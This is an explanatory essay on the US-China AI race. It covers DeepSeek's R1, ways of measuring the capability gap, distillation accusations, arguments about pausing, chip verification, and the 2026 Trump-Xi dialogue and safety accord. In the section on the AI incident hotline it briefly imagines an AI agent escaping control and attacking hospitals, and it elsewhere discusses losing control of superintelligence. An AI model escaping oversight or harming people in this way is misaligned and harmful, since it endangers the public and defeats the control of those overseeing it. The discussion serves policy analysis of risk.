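Leading researchers have the least to fear because every large lab wants to hire them, as Meta's enormous pay offers in 2025 confirmed. A researcher whose employer fails will probably have another job within weeks, but their shares may lose most of their value. Someone who joined Adept when investors valued it at $1 billion might have counted on a large stake and then received almost nothing for it. A new employer often makes up for this loss with shares of its own.

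Other staff have more to lose. A recruiter or salesperson has fewer job offers and less influence over the terms of a deal, and their shares might be a larger part of their savings.

### Why OpenAI or Anthropic might not fare so well

These are only a few cases, and they all happened while the largest technology companies had plenty of money and badly wanted AI researchers. Google paid $2.7 billion in its Character.AI deal, about three days of Alphabet's revenue. Repaying the $141 billion that Anthropic had raised by October 2026 would cost as much as 52 such deals, and no company could treat that as a hiring expense.

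Anthropic's commitments are also more than 2,000 times the amount Stability AI's suppliers gave up, which was about $400 million in forgiven bills and cancelled orders. Cloud companies with their own lenders to repay could not forgive bills that large. They would need to find another tenant, as SpaceX did when it rented computing power to Anthropic.

All of the labs described here failed, or nearly failed, during a boom, so their soft landings are better evidence of what happens when one lab falls behind than of what would happen if the whole industry ran short of money. If investors lost faith in every lab at once, tenants would be scarce, and even well-known researchers might have to wait for a job.

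Regulators could also make it harder for a struggling lab to repay its investors if they treated every licence-and-hire deal as a merger and blocked it. Its researchers could still resign and join the same large company, so most of the extra loss would fall on investors and on staff who did not get an offer.

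## DeepSeek's R1 in January 2025: a test of the fear of losing the lead

In January 2025, DeepSeek, a company that grew out of a hedge fund in Hangzhou, China, released R1, a model that came close to OpenAI's best and had apparently cost very little to train. Many American investors and politicians feared that the United States had lost its lead over China. When Inflection and Stability AI dropped out of the race, their investors and staff had borne the loss, and the American lead had not changed.

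DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January. It was a reasoning model, which works through a problem step by step before answering. OpenAI had introduced its first such model, o1, only four months earlier. R1 was also open-weight, meaning anyone could download it and run it on their own computers. Within a week, DeepSeek's app had topped Apple's US chart of free downloads.

### What the $5.6 million paid for

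The cost figure came from DeepSeek's December 2024 report on V3, the model it used to build R1. Training V3 took 2.788 million GPU hours on Nvidia H800 chips, which DeepSeek priced at an assumed rent of $2 an hour, for a total of $5.576 million. In *China just redefined the global AI race*, Marcus (2025) put this at roughly a fiftieth of the cost of previous models.

DeepSeek had explained in its report that the sum covered only the official training run, not the earlier research and experiments. It also excluded wages and the price of the chips. DeepSeek later put the cost of turning V3 into R1 at $294,000, again counting only computing time.

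Amodei replied that week in an essay, *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*. He said Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of the models people were comparing with DeepSeek's, had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, not billions. He also estimated that the cost of reaching a given level of capability was falling about fourfold a year, and that V3 roughly matched American models seven to ten months older. At that rate, matching a $30 million American model nine months later would cost about $11 million. DeepSeek said it needed about half that, which is impressive but far more than a fiftieth of the American model's cost.

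Estimates from the research group Epoch AI also suggest that DeepSeek was unusually efficient. R1 took about a fifth as much computation to train as GPT-4 and scored much higher. xAI's Grok 3, released a month after R1, used nearly 90 times as much computation to reach about the same score, though R1 had the advantage of reasoning step by step.

### The market on 27 January

On Monday 27 January, Nvidia's shares fell 17%, cutting its market value by about $590 billion, then the largest one-day loss in stock market history. Gul (2026) writes in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* that DeepSeek wiped $1 trillion off American technology shares as a whole.

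| Company | Main business | Share price on 27 January 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Vistra | Electricity | Down 28% |
| Constellation Energy | Electricity | Down 21% |
| Nvidia | AI chips | Down 17% |
| Broadcom | Chips | Down 17% |
| Oracle | Software and cloud computing | Down 14% |
| Alphabet | Search advertising | Down 4% |
| Microsoft | Software and cloud computing | Down 2% |
| Meta | Social media advertising | Up 2% |
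| Apple | Phones | Up 3% |

Shares fell most in companies that sold chips, electricity or computing power to the AI industry. Shares in Meta and Apple, which could use cheap AI in their own products, rose. Investors were therefore mostly worried that American companies would need fewer data centres. If they had expected Chinese companies to take over the AI business, Meta's shares should have fallen too. Their worry was reasonable, because OpenAI and its partners had announced Stargate, a $500 billion plan to build data centres, six days earlier.

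Nvidia's shares rose 9% the next day and by 20 February were within 2% of their price before the drop. They then fell again, partly because of new tariffs, and did not close above that price until June.

Nvidia's sales never fell. Its revenue was $39.3 billion in the quarter that ended the day before the crash and about $44.1 billion in the next one. In November 2026 it reported $115.8 billion for one quarter. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had predicted something like this at the time, saying that people would use far more AI as it became cheaper, as happened with coal when steam engines became more efficient.

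Marcus expected R1 to do lasting harm to OpenAI, which he thought might become "the WeWork of AI", a reference to the office company that collapsed. Investors valued OpenAI at $157 billion in October 2024 and at $1.25 trillion by November 2026.

These numbers show that R1 did not ruin the American AI industry, but they don't show whether the country kept its lead. Nvidia would sell plenty of chips in a close race, perhaps more than in one with a clear leader.

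### More spending, tighter chip controls or more open models

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen called R1 "AI's Sputnik moment". When the Soviet Union launched the first satellite in 1957, the United States responded by creating NASA and spending heavily on science. The comparison suggests that the United States should spend more in response to R1 too. But the Soviet Union kept its rocket designs secret, while DeepSeek published its model and much of its method, so American labs could learn from R1 immediately.

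President Trump called R1 a "wake-up call" for American industry. Altman said that OpenAI would release better models and that computing power mattered more than ever. Zuckerberg told investors that heavy spending would still give Meta an advantage. Altman and Zuckerberg had announced large spending plans days before the crash, and neither cut them.

Amodei used R1 to argue for tighter controls on chip exports to China. He wrote that when training becomes cheaper, labs spend the savings on training smarter models. He expected AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything to arrive around 2026 or 2027 and to need millions of chips. If China could not get them, the United States and its allies might gain a long-lasting lead. On this view, DeepSeek's efficiency made the controls more important, because the company would get more out of every chip it could buy.

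Marcus drew the opposite conclusion. He argued that the controls had forced Chinese engineers to do more with less and had "accidentally upped their technical game". He also quoted a reply from the policy researcher Miles Brundage, who said that DeepSeek would still have benefited from more chips, and that OpenAI's larger supply let it move so quickly from o1 to its successor, o3. Both may be right, because a shortage can teach a lab to be efficient and still slow it down.

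People also disagreed about open models. Nolan (2025), in *Is China about to win the AI race?*, reports that Anjney Midha, a partner at Andreessen's firm, cited R1 when urging American companies to close the gap in open models. OpenAI released an open model in August 2025. Marcus wanted Congress to investigate whether Meta had helped China catch up by giving its models away, because DeepSeek had reportedly started by retraining Meta's Llama.

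### How to calculate a gap in months

Epoch AI combines many test results into a single score for each model. It measures the gap on any given day as the time since the leading American model last scored no higher than that day's best Chinese model, treating scores within a point of each other as equal. For example, OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and the first Chinese model to beat it came out in May 2024, so the gap was 14 months. Between 2023 and the end of 2025, the gap averaged seven months and never fell below four.

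Measured this way, the gap grows by a day every day until a better Chinese model comes out, and then it suddenly shrinks. A headline about China catching up or falling behind can therefore depend on which month the journalist chose.

The US government's AI testing centre, CAISI (2026), found that DeepSeek's V4 Pro, released in April 2026, was about eight months behind American models. CAISI borrowed its method from school examinations. It gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and assumes that the chance of success is 1/(1 + e^−(θ − δ)), so a model whose ability equals a task's difficulty succeeds half the time. CAISI fits these values to the results of 35 models on 16 sets of tests, then works out when American models reached V4 Pro's ability.

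On CAISI's published scale, V4 scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. Every 200 points triples the odds of solving a task, so GPT-5.5's odds were roughly 13 times V4's. If V4 has a 50% chance of solving a task, GPT-5.5 has about a 93% chance.

DeepSeek's own tests put V4 only about two months behind. V4 and GPT-5.5 both scored 96% on a 2024 university mathematics contest. But GPT-5.5 scored 78% and V4 44% on a private CAISI test of rewriting software tools in another programming language. CAISI's estimate is more convincing because CAISI chose its tests before seeing the results, and DeepSeek could not have prepared for the private ones. CAISI belongs to a government competing with China, but it also reported that V4 was cheaper than a comparable American model on five of seven tests.

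Estimates of the gap have varied a good deal since then. Epoch AI calculated in May that open-weight models, the best of which are Chinese, had trailed closed ones by an average of four months since January. Import AI (2026) reported that the UK's AI Security Institute found a gap of four to seven months in hacking skills, down from six to ten through most of 2025.

Then, on 16 July, the Chinese lab Moonshot released Kimi K3. It beat the best public models from Anthropic and OpenAI in a ranking for designing web pages and other interfaces, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). DW's *US-China AI rivalry heats up as Chinese models gain ground* (2026) called K3 the latest Chinese model to "rock financial markets". But in hacking tests by the British and American governments, it did significantly worse than the newest frontier models, according to *UK AISI / CAISI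 Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

By autumn, Chinese and Western publications were describing the gap very differently. In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at about 3%, the lowest on record. In late November, Ahmed's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (2026) warned that it could reach nine months. Both estimates could be correct. Most good models get nearly full marks on easy tests, so a gap of a few percentage points on those tests can correspond to many months of progress on hard ones.

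These estimates suggest that China's best models are four to nine months behind the best public American models. The gap to American labs' unreleased models is larger, but outsiders cannot measure it.

### Computing power and use

The gap in computing power is much wider. In one year Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as the Chinese labs MiniMax and Zhipu (now Z.AI) combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs*. A lab with so little compute can still train a good model, as DeepSeek did, but it can't run as many experiments or serve as many customers.

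Chinese labs partly make up for this by renting data centres abroad, which new American rules are making harder. Moonshot usually releases a major model every six months but expects to need at least 12 if it loses all access to overseas computing, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

China does better on electricity and on some measures of use. Nolan writes that subsidized power and simpler rules make it easier to run data centres there. He also writes that by November 2025 China had overtaken the United States in downloads of open models. Downloads are a poor measure of use, though, because they do not count people who use ChatGPT or Claude online. When CAISI tested earlier DeepSeek models, it found that they trailed American ones in adoption but were contributing to a rapid rise in worldwide use of Chinese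 AI.

Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* treats chips, models and applications as separate contests. China is very far behind in chips but most likely to come out ahead in applications, because it is already better at most advanced manufacturing and at building infrastructure. A country could therefore train the best models and still earn less from AI than a rival that uses slightly worse models in more factories.

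In November 2025, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that China was "going to win the AI race", and then, in the same week, that it was "nanoseconds behind". Nvidia wants to sell chips to China, so Huang had a reason to argue that export controls were failing.

### How a lab learns from a rival's model

Distillation means training one model on the answers of a stronger one. A lab sends the stronger model many questions, often asking it to show its reasoning. The lab then discards the bad answers and trains its own model to produce answers like the rest. At $25 per million tokens (a token is a short piece of text), a billion tokens of answers would cost $25,000. The other lab might have spent billions of dollars working out how to produce answers that good.

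Labs routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones. Distilling a competitor's model is more controversial, and American labs forbid customers from using their models' answers to build rival models.

In September 2026, three American security agencies accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of distillation on an industrial scale. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) describes labs buying premium subscriptions in bulk and sharing them among developers, and using middlemen known as "transfer stations" to get around bans on Chinese users. The agencies say distillation is the core of these companies' strategy and that the Chinese government probably knows about it. They also call DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure misleading because it leaves out the true cost of the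 data DeepSeek obtained through distillation.

The agencies' evidence about R1 itself is weak. They list 12 American models that DeepSeek supposedly distilled to train R1 and V3, but at least eight of these, including GPT-5 and Grok 4, came out after R1. DeepSeek could have used some of them for later versions of R1 and V3, but the agencies date this distillation to between late 2024 and mid-2025, and one of the models, Claude Sonnet 4.5, did not come out until September 2025.

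The accusation against Moonshot matters more for the size of the lead today. The agencies say Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to train K3. Fable came out in June and K3 in mid-July, so Moonshot would have had only weeks to copy from Fable. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that K3's poor hacking results support the accusation. K3 may have done poorly because American labs restrict their models' help with hacking, which would leave Moonshot less to copy.

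China's commerce ministry called the accusations groundless. It argued that distillation is a neutral technique that developers use everywhere, including in the United States, and that calling it an attack is a double standard (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). It also threatened countermeasures if the United States used distillation as an excuse to suppress Chinese companies. The technique is common, as the ministry says, but that does not answer the complaint that Chinese labs broke the terms of service and disguised who they were.

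Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents for *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026). It found increasingly sophisticated use of American models' answers to train Chinese models, a practice called distillation. An American official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason the gap has narrowed, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in the question, cited distillation in July when it called for tighter export controls, according to *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* (Seth, 2026).

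### Why racing also speeds up the rival

If Chinese labs learn a lot from American models, each better American model also helps them improve. In a made-up example, the leader's models gain 10 points a month on some scale. The follower would gain 3 points a month without help, and copying also closes a tenth of the gap each month. The gap settles at 70 points, or seven months of the leader's progress, because copying then adds 7 points a month and the follower also gains 10. The table shows where the lead settles if the leader changes speed or makes copying harder.

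| Leader's monthly gain | Share of the gap copied each month | Follower's monthly gain | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 10% | 10 points | 7 months |
| 20 points | 10% | 20 points | 8.5 months |
| 5 points | 10% | 5 points | 4 months |
| 5 points | 5% | 5 points | 8 months |

Doubling its speed gains the leader only six weeks and makes its rival twice as fast too. Slowing to half speed shrinks its lead to four months, but the leader can more than make up for that by halving the amount of copying.

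The result depends on how fast the follower could improve without help. If Chinese labs could gain 6 points a month by themselves, a leader that slowed to 5 would eventually lose its lead. tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) ask, in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, what the gap would be if American labs slowed down. They distinguish what Chinese labs can do with their own chips, data and talent from what those labs get from the United States, including through distillation, smuggled chips and espionage. Nobody has measured well how much each contributes. The newsletter essay *America First* cites a rough estimate for K3 and concludes that slowing American models would very plausibly slow open models elsewhere too.

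American labs can make copying harder, and some already have. The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026) reports that new blocks at OpenAI and Anthropic, together with the rules on overseas data centres, have delayed Z.AI's GLM-5.5. The security agencies also recommend subtly altering the answers given to suspected copiers, though an honest customer wrongly suspected of copying would get worse answers without knowing why.

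A lab could prevent most distillation by not releasing its best model, but then it could not sell access to that model. Anthropic and OpenAI need that income to pay for computing power, so the fear of bankruptcy gives them a reason to release the models that help Chinese labs catch up.

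## The United States and China: the national case for not slowing down

American officials accuse Chinese labs of copying American models, but they have not concluded that American labs should slow down. They fear that China would use the time to catch up.

*America's AI Action Plan*, which the Trump administration released in July 2025, proposes more than 90 policies under the motto "Winning the Race". It says that "whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global AI standards" and gain economically and militarily. Trump wrote in the plan that AI and similar technologies could "reshape the global balance of power", according to GovCIO Media's *White House Unveils AI Action Plan to Secure Global Dominance*.

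### What American officials say the country would lose

Two of the four losses the plan covers are military power and economic growth. The plan says the armed forces must adopt AI "aggressively" to remain the strongest in the world, and it predicts that AI will bring something like a new industrial revolution. If China led, Americans would still benefit from AI by using Chinese models or slightly weaker American ones, but more of the profit would go to Chinese companies.

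The administration also fears losing foreign markets and the power to set technical standards. The plan argued that other countries will buy AI from America's rivals if the United States doesn't meet their demand. Michael Kratsios, the head of the White House science office, promoted American AI exports and rejected global governance of AI at a summit in India in February 2026 (The White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026)).

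The final concern is political values. People around the world could end up getting their information from AI systems that avoid subjects such as the Tiananmen Square massacre, so the plan directs government researchers to test Chinese models for censorship and Communist Party talking points. This risk depends more on which models people use than on which country has the best one.

Trump was already citing the US lead over China as a reason to avoid new rules before the labs asked for a slowdown. In May 2026 he cancelled a signing event for an order on frontier models, saying he did not want to "get in the way of that lead". The order relied on voluntary cooperation from the companies, and Trump later signed a revised version without a ceremony, as Fortune (2026) reports.

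Bessent said in early September that the United States could not pause because China would not. When Amodei, Altman and Musk called for a slower pace a few days later, Trump told reporters that the country was ahead and he wanted to keep it that way. TechRadar's *Pacing The Frontier* reports that he blamed "very negative forces" for the growing opposition to AI. Open Magazine's *AI's Brake War* (2026) quotes him as saying, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

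The White House science adviser answered differently, saying the labs were free to stop. Each lab is free to stop alone, but the labs were asking for restraint on everyone. The adviser's answer is also hard to reconcile with Bessent's. If a pause would endanger the country, the government should be concerned about labs pausing whenever they like.

### From decisive power to "no pause"

No American official seems to have set out the whole argument step by step, but it needs four claims:

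1. Advanced AI gives decisive power to the country that has it first.
2. China would take the lead if the United States slowed down.
3. China would not slow down too.
4. A Chinese lead would be worse than the dangers of racing.

If all four are true, the United States should not pause. None of them is obviously false, but each is less certain than Bessent and Trump made it sound.

The history of nuclear weapons gives some reason to doubt that being first is decisive. The United States was the only country with an atomic bomb from 1945 to 1949, yet the Soviet Union took control of most of Eastern Europe in those years. AI might be different, because a country whose AI was rapidly improving itself might find weaknesses in all of its rival's computer systems before the rival could respond. But it would need a big enough lead to act on what it found, and a few months may be too short to turn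 better software into better weapons.

Whether China would take the lead depends on how long the pause lasted. If the best Chinese models are eight months behind and Chinese labs continue at their present pace, a three-month American pause would leave the United States five months ahead. If American labs instead worked at half speed for a year, they would lose six months and still be two months ahead. But if their lead were only four months, the same year at half speed would put China two months ahead.

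These calculations may be too pessimistic, because Chinese labs would have fewer new American models to copy. They would be too optimistic if recursive self-improvement made a month's lead worth more than it is now. *The real AI threat isn't China, it's accelerationism* (Hyams, 2026) cites an estimate that Chinese companies own only about 5% of the world's AI computing capacity. That figure understates what they can use, because they can rent more abroad, but it suggests that they would struggle to pull far ahead during a short pause.

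Bessent stated as fact that China would not pause. The United States does not appear to have proposed a joint pause, so nobody knows how China would respond. China's leaders may have their own reasons to want one. Hyams reports that in September the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, argued that AI threatens the Communist Party's rule and called for more control over the technology. But a government can control what chatbots tell people without slowing the development of new models.

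The last claim requires a comparison that American officials rarely make. Suppose slowing down would raise the chance of a Chinese lead from 10% to 25%, but cut the chance of people losing control of AI from 10% to 5%. Slowing down would then be the better choice if losing control were more than three times as bad as a Chinese lead, because the chance of a Chinese lead would rise by 15 percentage points while the chance of losing control would fall by five.

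Axios reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, puts the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. The United States could recover from falling behind China, as it recovered from falling behind the Soviet Union in space, but humanity could not recover from extinction. Anyone who takes Hubinger's estimate seriously will find it hard to agree with Bessent that "nothing else matters" if China pulls ahead, though that view may be reasonable for someone who thinks the danger is closer to one in a million.

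Even if all four claims are true, the government has other ways to protect the lead, such as keeping advanced chips from China. The Trump administration has instead reopened sales of Nvidia's AI chips to China. Hyams argues that the administration would not be "arming China" if it were worried about a foreign threat. Supporters answer that the sales keep Chinese companies dependent on American technology. China's government may agree, since it had not approved purchases of Nvidia's H200 chip by May 2026. According to Fudan University, Trump said this was because "they want to develop their own".

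### Five races instead of one

Brian Jackson of the research organization RAND, drawing on work by Kahl, Mitre and Predd, describes five AI races rather than the single one implied by "Whoever wins AI, wins." *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) lists the races to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people at most kinds of work), to use AI in the military and intelligence services, to spread it through the economy, to dominate the global market, and to manage its risks.

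The last column of the table goes beyond Jackson's analysis. It gives the likely effect on each race if American labs stopped training more capable models for some months but kept selling the ones they had.

| Race | What a country loses by coming second | Likely effect of an American pause |
|---|---|---|
| Developing AGI | Early use of the most capable systems | The lead shrinks if China carries on |
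| Military use | An advantage in weapons, planning and intelligence | Small at first, because armed forces take years to adopt new technology |
| Economic adoption | Higher productivity | Small at first, because many companies make little use of the models they already have |
| Global markets | Export income and influence over standards | Depends on whether foreign buyers want the best model or the cheapest |
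| Risk management | Money and possibly lives, through accidents | Helpful if labs and regulators use the time well |

A country could lead in AGI and still have a less productive economy than its rival. Jackson cites a 2026 survey by the consulting firm Deloitte in which almost a quarter of companies already using AI made at least moderate use of AI agents, but only a fifth had a mature system for governing autonomous agents. A more capable model would not help companies without one much until they learned to use it safely.

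Jackson, borrowing a comparison from the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, likens developing AGI to a sprint and spreading its benefits to a marathon that starts at the sprint's finish line. Each runner also carries a load, which represents the harm from accidents, misuse and disruption. Jackson thinks a country should aim for the largest benefit after subtracting that harm.

In a hypothetical example, one country gets advanced AI two years before another. Each country gains $500 billion a year from it, but the leader loses 40% of that to accidents and the follower, which prepared better, loses 20%. The leader keeps $300 billion a year and the follower $400 billion. Eight years after the leader got the technology, each has kept a total of $2.4 trillion, and the follower is ahead from then on.

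Jackson's argument assumes that the leader doesn't use its two-year lead to stop the other country from catching up. If AI gave the leader the power to do that, the marathon would never take place. The argument is therefore a good answer to the fear of losing economically, but a weaker one to the fear of losing militarily.

### What China says it wants

China's State Council, the country's cabinet, also called AI a new focus of international competition in its 2017 plan for developing the technology. It wanted China to match the world's leaders by 2020, make major breakthroughs by 2025 and become the main global centre of AI innovation by 2030. It hoped the core AI industry would by then be worth more than 1 trillion yuan a year (about $150 billion at the time), and related industries ten times as much.

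The State Council expected AI to improve national defence as well as the economy. It also wrote that AI had an irreplaceable role in maintaining social stability, which in practice includes surveillance. The party therefore has its own political stake in AI. Its leaders fear losing control of the country, a greater loss than the election an American government might lose by falling behind.

Since then Chinese policy has concentrated on putting AI to use. The State Council's "AI Plus" policy of August 2025 aims for intelligent devices and AI agents to reach more than 70% use in key areas by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. The party leadership's proposals for the current five-year plan, which runs until 2030, were published in October 2025 and include taking "the commanding heights" of industrial applications of AI. This suggests that China wants to compete, but a country can try to lead in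 industrial applications without building the world's most capable model.

The same proposals call for "extraordinary measures" to achieve breakthroughs in computer chips and other technologies that China still buys from abroad. American export controls have made these breakthroughs more urgent. In Chinese policy, falling behind often means depending on a supplier that can cut China off, so a slowdown that left the United States in control of the chip supply would not remove the fear of being cut off.

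China's proposals for governing AI reflect the same concern. In its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, the government said AI should always remain under human control but opposed "exclusive groups" that keep other countries from developing the technology. In July 2025 it proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, possibly based in Shanghai. That would give developing countries more of a say. It would also give China more influence over standards, and losing that influence is one of Washington's fears.

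This helps explain why the Chinese government reacted so badly to the American slowdown proposals. TechRadar reports that it called them "fearmongering" from a "Cold War playbook". Guo Jiakun, a Foreign Ministry spokesperson, said fearmongering and confrontation would disrupt global AI governance and "serve no one's interests".

Amodei had written that a Chinese lead would gravely endanger the world in the same essay that asked for a slowdown. A Chinese official could easily read that as a proposal to slow down only once China was safely behind. Open Magazine describes China as promoting cooperation while rejecting the idea that governance is a contest China must be prevented from winning. Guo's reply is therefore evidence that China will not accept a slowdown designed to preserve an American lead, but weaker evidence about whether it would accept one on equal terms.

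### The case against the race

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at Cambridge University, argued in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025) that the race to superintelligence was largely an American story, because Chinese leaders had shown much more interest in practical uses of AI than in building a system that would dominate the world. American companies could use the fear of China to argue against regulation. Ó hÉigeartaigh's greater worry was that the story could come true, since China's leaders would be reckless not to prepare if American leaders keep announcing that they will use AI to dominate.

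Ó hÉigeartaigh is probably right about the government's priorities, but the evidence on Chinese companies is less reassuring. DeepSeek's founder has said the company's goal is AGI, and Moonshot came close to the American frontier in July 2026. Chinese labs can join a race without the government directing it. The government could also change its priorities quickly if a domestic lab came close to winning.

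Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman, in *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), accepted the claim that superintelligence would give its owner decisive power, but argued that this makes racing a mistake. If China believed the United States was about to gain such power, it might attack data centres or start a war to prevent it. Racing would also make the winner more likely to lose control of its own system. If the winner kept control, whoever ran the system could ignore courts, voters and rivals at home, so the United States might lose its democracy even if it defeated China.

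Katzke and Futerman call the situation a trust dilemma, in which both sides would rather slow down together than race, but neither wants to slow down alone. In the better-known prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing no matter what the other does. In the invented example below, higher numbers are better for the United States.

| | China slows down | China races |
|---|---|---|
| United States slows down | 4 | 0 |
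| United States races | 3 | 2 |

Let p be the probability that China slows down. Slowing down is worth 4p to the United States on average, and racing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p. Slowing down is better when 4p is greater than 2 + p, or when p is above two thirds. An American president who thought China had only a 50% chance of keeping its word should race, even though both countries would prefer a joint slowdown.

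A large American lead makes it safer to offer a slowdown. If the United States could slow down alone for a while and stay ahead, that outcome might be worth 1 instead of 0, and the country would then need to be only 50% sure that China would slow down too. American officials, however, usually treat the lead as a reason not to offer a slowdown.

If racing while China slows down is worth 5 instead of 3 in this example, racing is better at every value of p. So Bessent and the critics disagree partly about whether winning the race would be good for the winner. Katzke and Futerman think it would not, because of the danger of losing control. Someone who believes American labs can keep control of superintelligence could accept their description of the race and still want to win it.

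Chris Hyams, a former chief executive of the job site Indeed, calls the claim that any slowdown would let China win the AI race "a self-serving con", because many people who make that claim profit from AI. He also thinks Chinese labs would probably slow down if they had fewer new American models to copy. Hyams has an interest too, since he sits on the board of a political group that campaigns for AI rules, though this is hardly comparable to owning a large share of an AI company.

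Hyams is less convincing about history. He contrasts today's race with the years after the Soviet Union got the bomb, when he says the United States led the greatest global collaboration in history. The United States did help set up international controls on nuclear technology, but it was also racing the Soviet Union and had built more than 30,000 nuclear warheads by the late 1960s. The world came close to nuclear war in 1962, and the two countries did not agree to limit their long-range missiles until 1972.

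### How each country could check the other

The best reply to the critics is that a joint slowdown is useless if either side can cheat. John Strand, who owns an American cybersecurity company, told TechRadar that slowing down works only when each side believes the other will too. In *The Beijing Brief* (2026), a Brookings Institution discussion, a speaker named Edelman said that the two governments do not trust each other, so their talks rest on mutual interest.

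Countries that didn't trust each other have made agreements before. In a 1987 treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union gave up a whole class of missiles and let each other's inspectors into their bases. AI models are harder to count than missiles, but training a frontier model takes huge numbers of chips, which need buildings, electricity and cooling. Satellites can spot large data centres, and few companies can make the most advanced chips.

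In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit, then a Harvard researcher, proposed a way to check how AI chips are being used. Each chip would occasionally save a small record of the model it was working on. Inspectors would examine a random sample of chips and ask the owner to show that the records came from permitted training. If 1% of a country's declared chips took part in a forbidden training run, a sample of 300 would include at least one of them about 95% of the time.

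Inspections work only for chips that the inspectors know about, and countries might hide some. A lab could also make progress with a better training method, which needs fewer chips and which satellites can't detect. And inspectors who learn enough to catch cheating might also learn how to copy the model. The United States would have more secrets to lose, since its models are better.

An agreement can work even if some violations go undetected, though. If the American lead is eight months, a small secret project that gains two or three months on the United States would not put China ahead. Verification would have to be much better if the countries were level, because a small violation could then decide the race. This is another reason the United States might get better terms by negotiating early.

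Some experts would start with much smaller steps. Xiao's *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026), published before the September summit, called for practical cooperation alongside competition. Another Chinese expert, quoted by the newsletter AI Safety in China, called a sweeping framework "unrealistic" but thought the two countries could exchange methods for testing AI safety and hold joint exercises. She warned that one country could mistake a malfunctioning AI system for a deliberate attack by the other.

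### What Trump and Xi agreed

The two governments had achieved little in earlier talks. Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) describes the results of their first official AI dialogue, in Geneva in May 2024, as modest. Later that year Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that people should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The Geneva talks did not continue after the US administration changed, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*.

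Trump and Xi agreed to restart official talks in May 2026. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment told ThePrint that before the two leaders' September summit in Washington, Chinese officials worried that the United States did not regulate its most advanced models enough. Each country had reason to fear the other's AI even if its own stayed ahead.

The White House published the results late on 25 September in its *Fact Sheet* (2026). The two countries set up a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using Trump's preferred name for AI, "to exchange views on risks and benefits", with the next exchange due by November. They also agreed to create "a bilateral communication channel" for AI incidents. Prokerala's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes both passages.

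Both countries promised to talk, but neither agreed to slow down, share its safety tests or let anyone inspect its data centres. Berkowitz (2026) points out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the governments have not made clear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each would have to tell the other. Beijing did not immediately comment on the White House's account, although Xi said during the visit that AI must develop under human control (*China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026)).

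A hotline could still prevent a disaster. If an American AI agent escaped and began attacking Chinese hospitals, for example, China's leaders would need to know quickly that nobody had ordered the attack. But a hotline only helps if the other side answers, and China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023.

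In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren recommend regular meetings on a narrow set of risks, modelled partly on the two countries' talks about accidents at sea. Regular contact would let officials agree on what counts as an incident before one happens. The maritime talks were still vulnerable to politics. China cancelled a round in 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan.

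Bessent had worked on the channel with Chinese officials the weekend before the summit, less than two weeks after saying the United States could not pause. Wanting to lead in AI is compatible with wanting to avoid a disaster. But Trump had little interest in going further. A week after the summit, he rejected calls to work with China on AI safety, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026).

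### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

Trump dealt with safety at home separately. On 29 September he signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Amodei, Pichai, Zuckerberg, Musk, Huang and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, companies that train and deploy frontier models should set up four layers of control:

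- Internal controls that monitor what models can do and how well they are aligned, during both training and use. These should cover cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, and models that break into other computer systems.
- An internal team that checks whether the controls work and whether the company fixes the problems it finds.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator.
- An independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of them.

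The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards. These are sensible measures, and a public promise may make them harder to abandon. But the accord creates no legal duties, though its text leaves open the possibility of turning the measures into law. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said that AI companies should police themselves.

Amodei and the White House disagreed about how much the accord had achieved. Amodei called it only "a start", while David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

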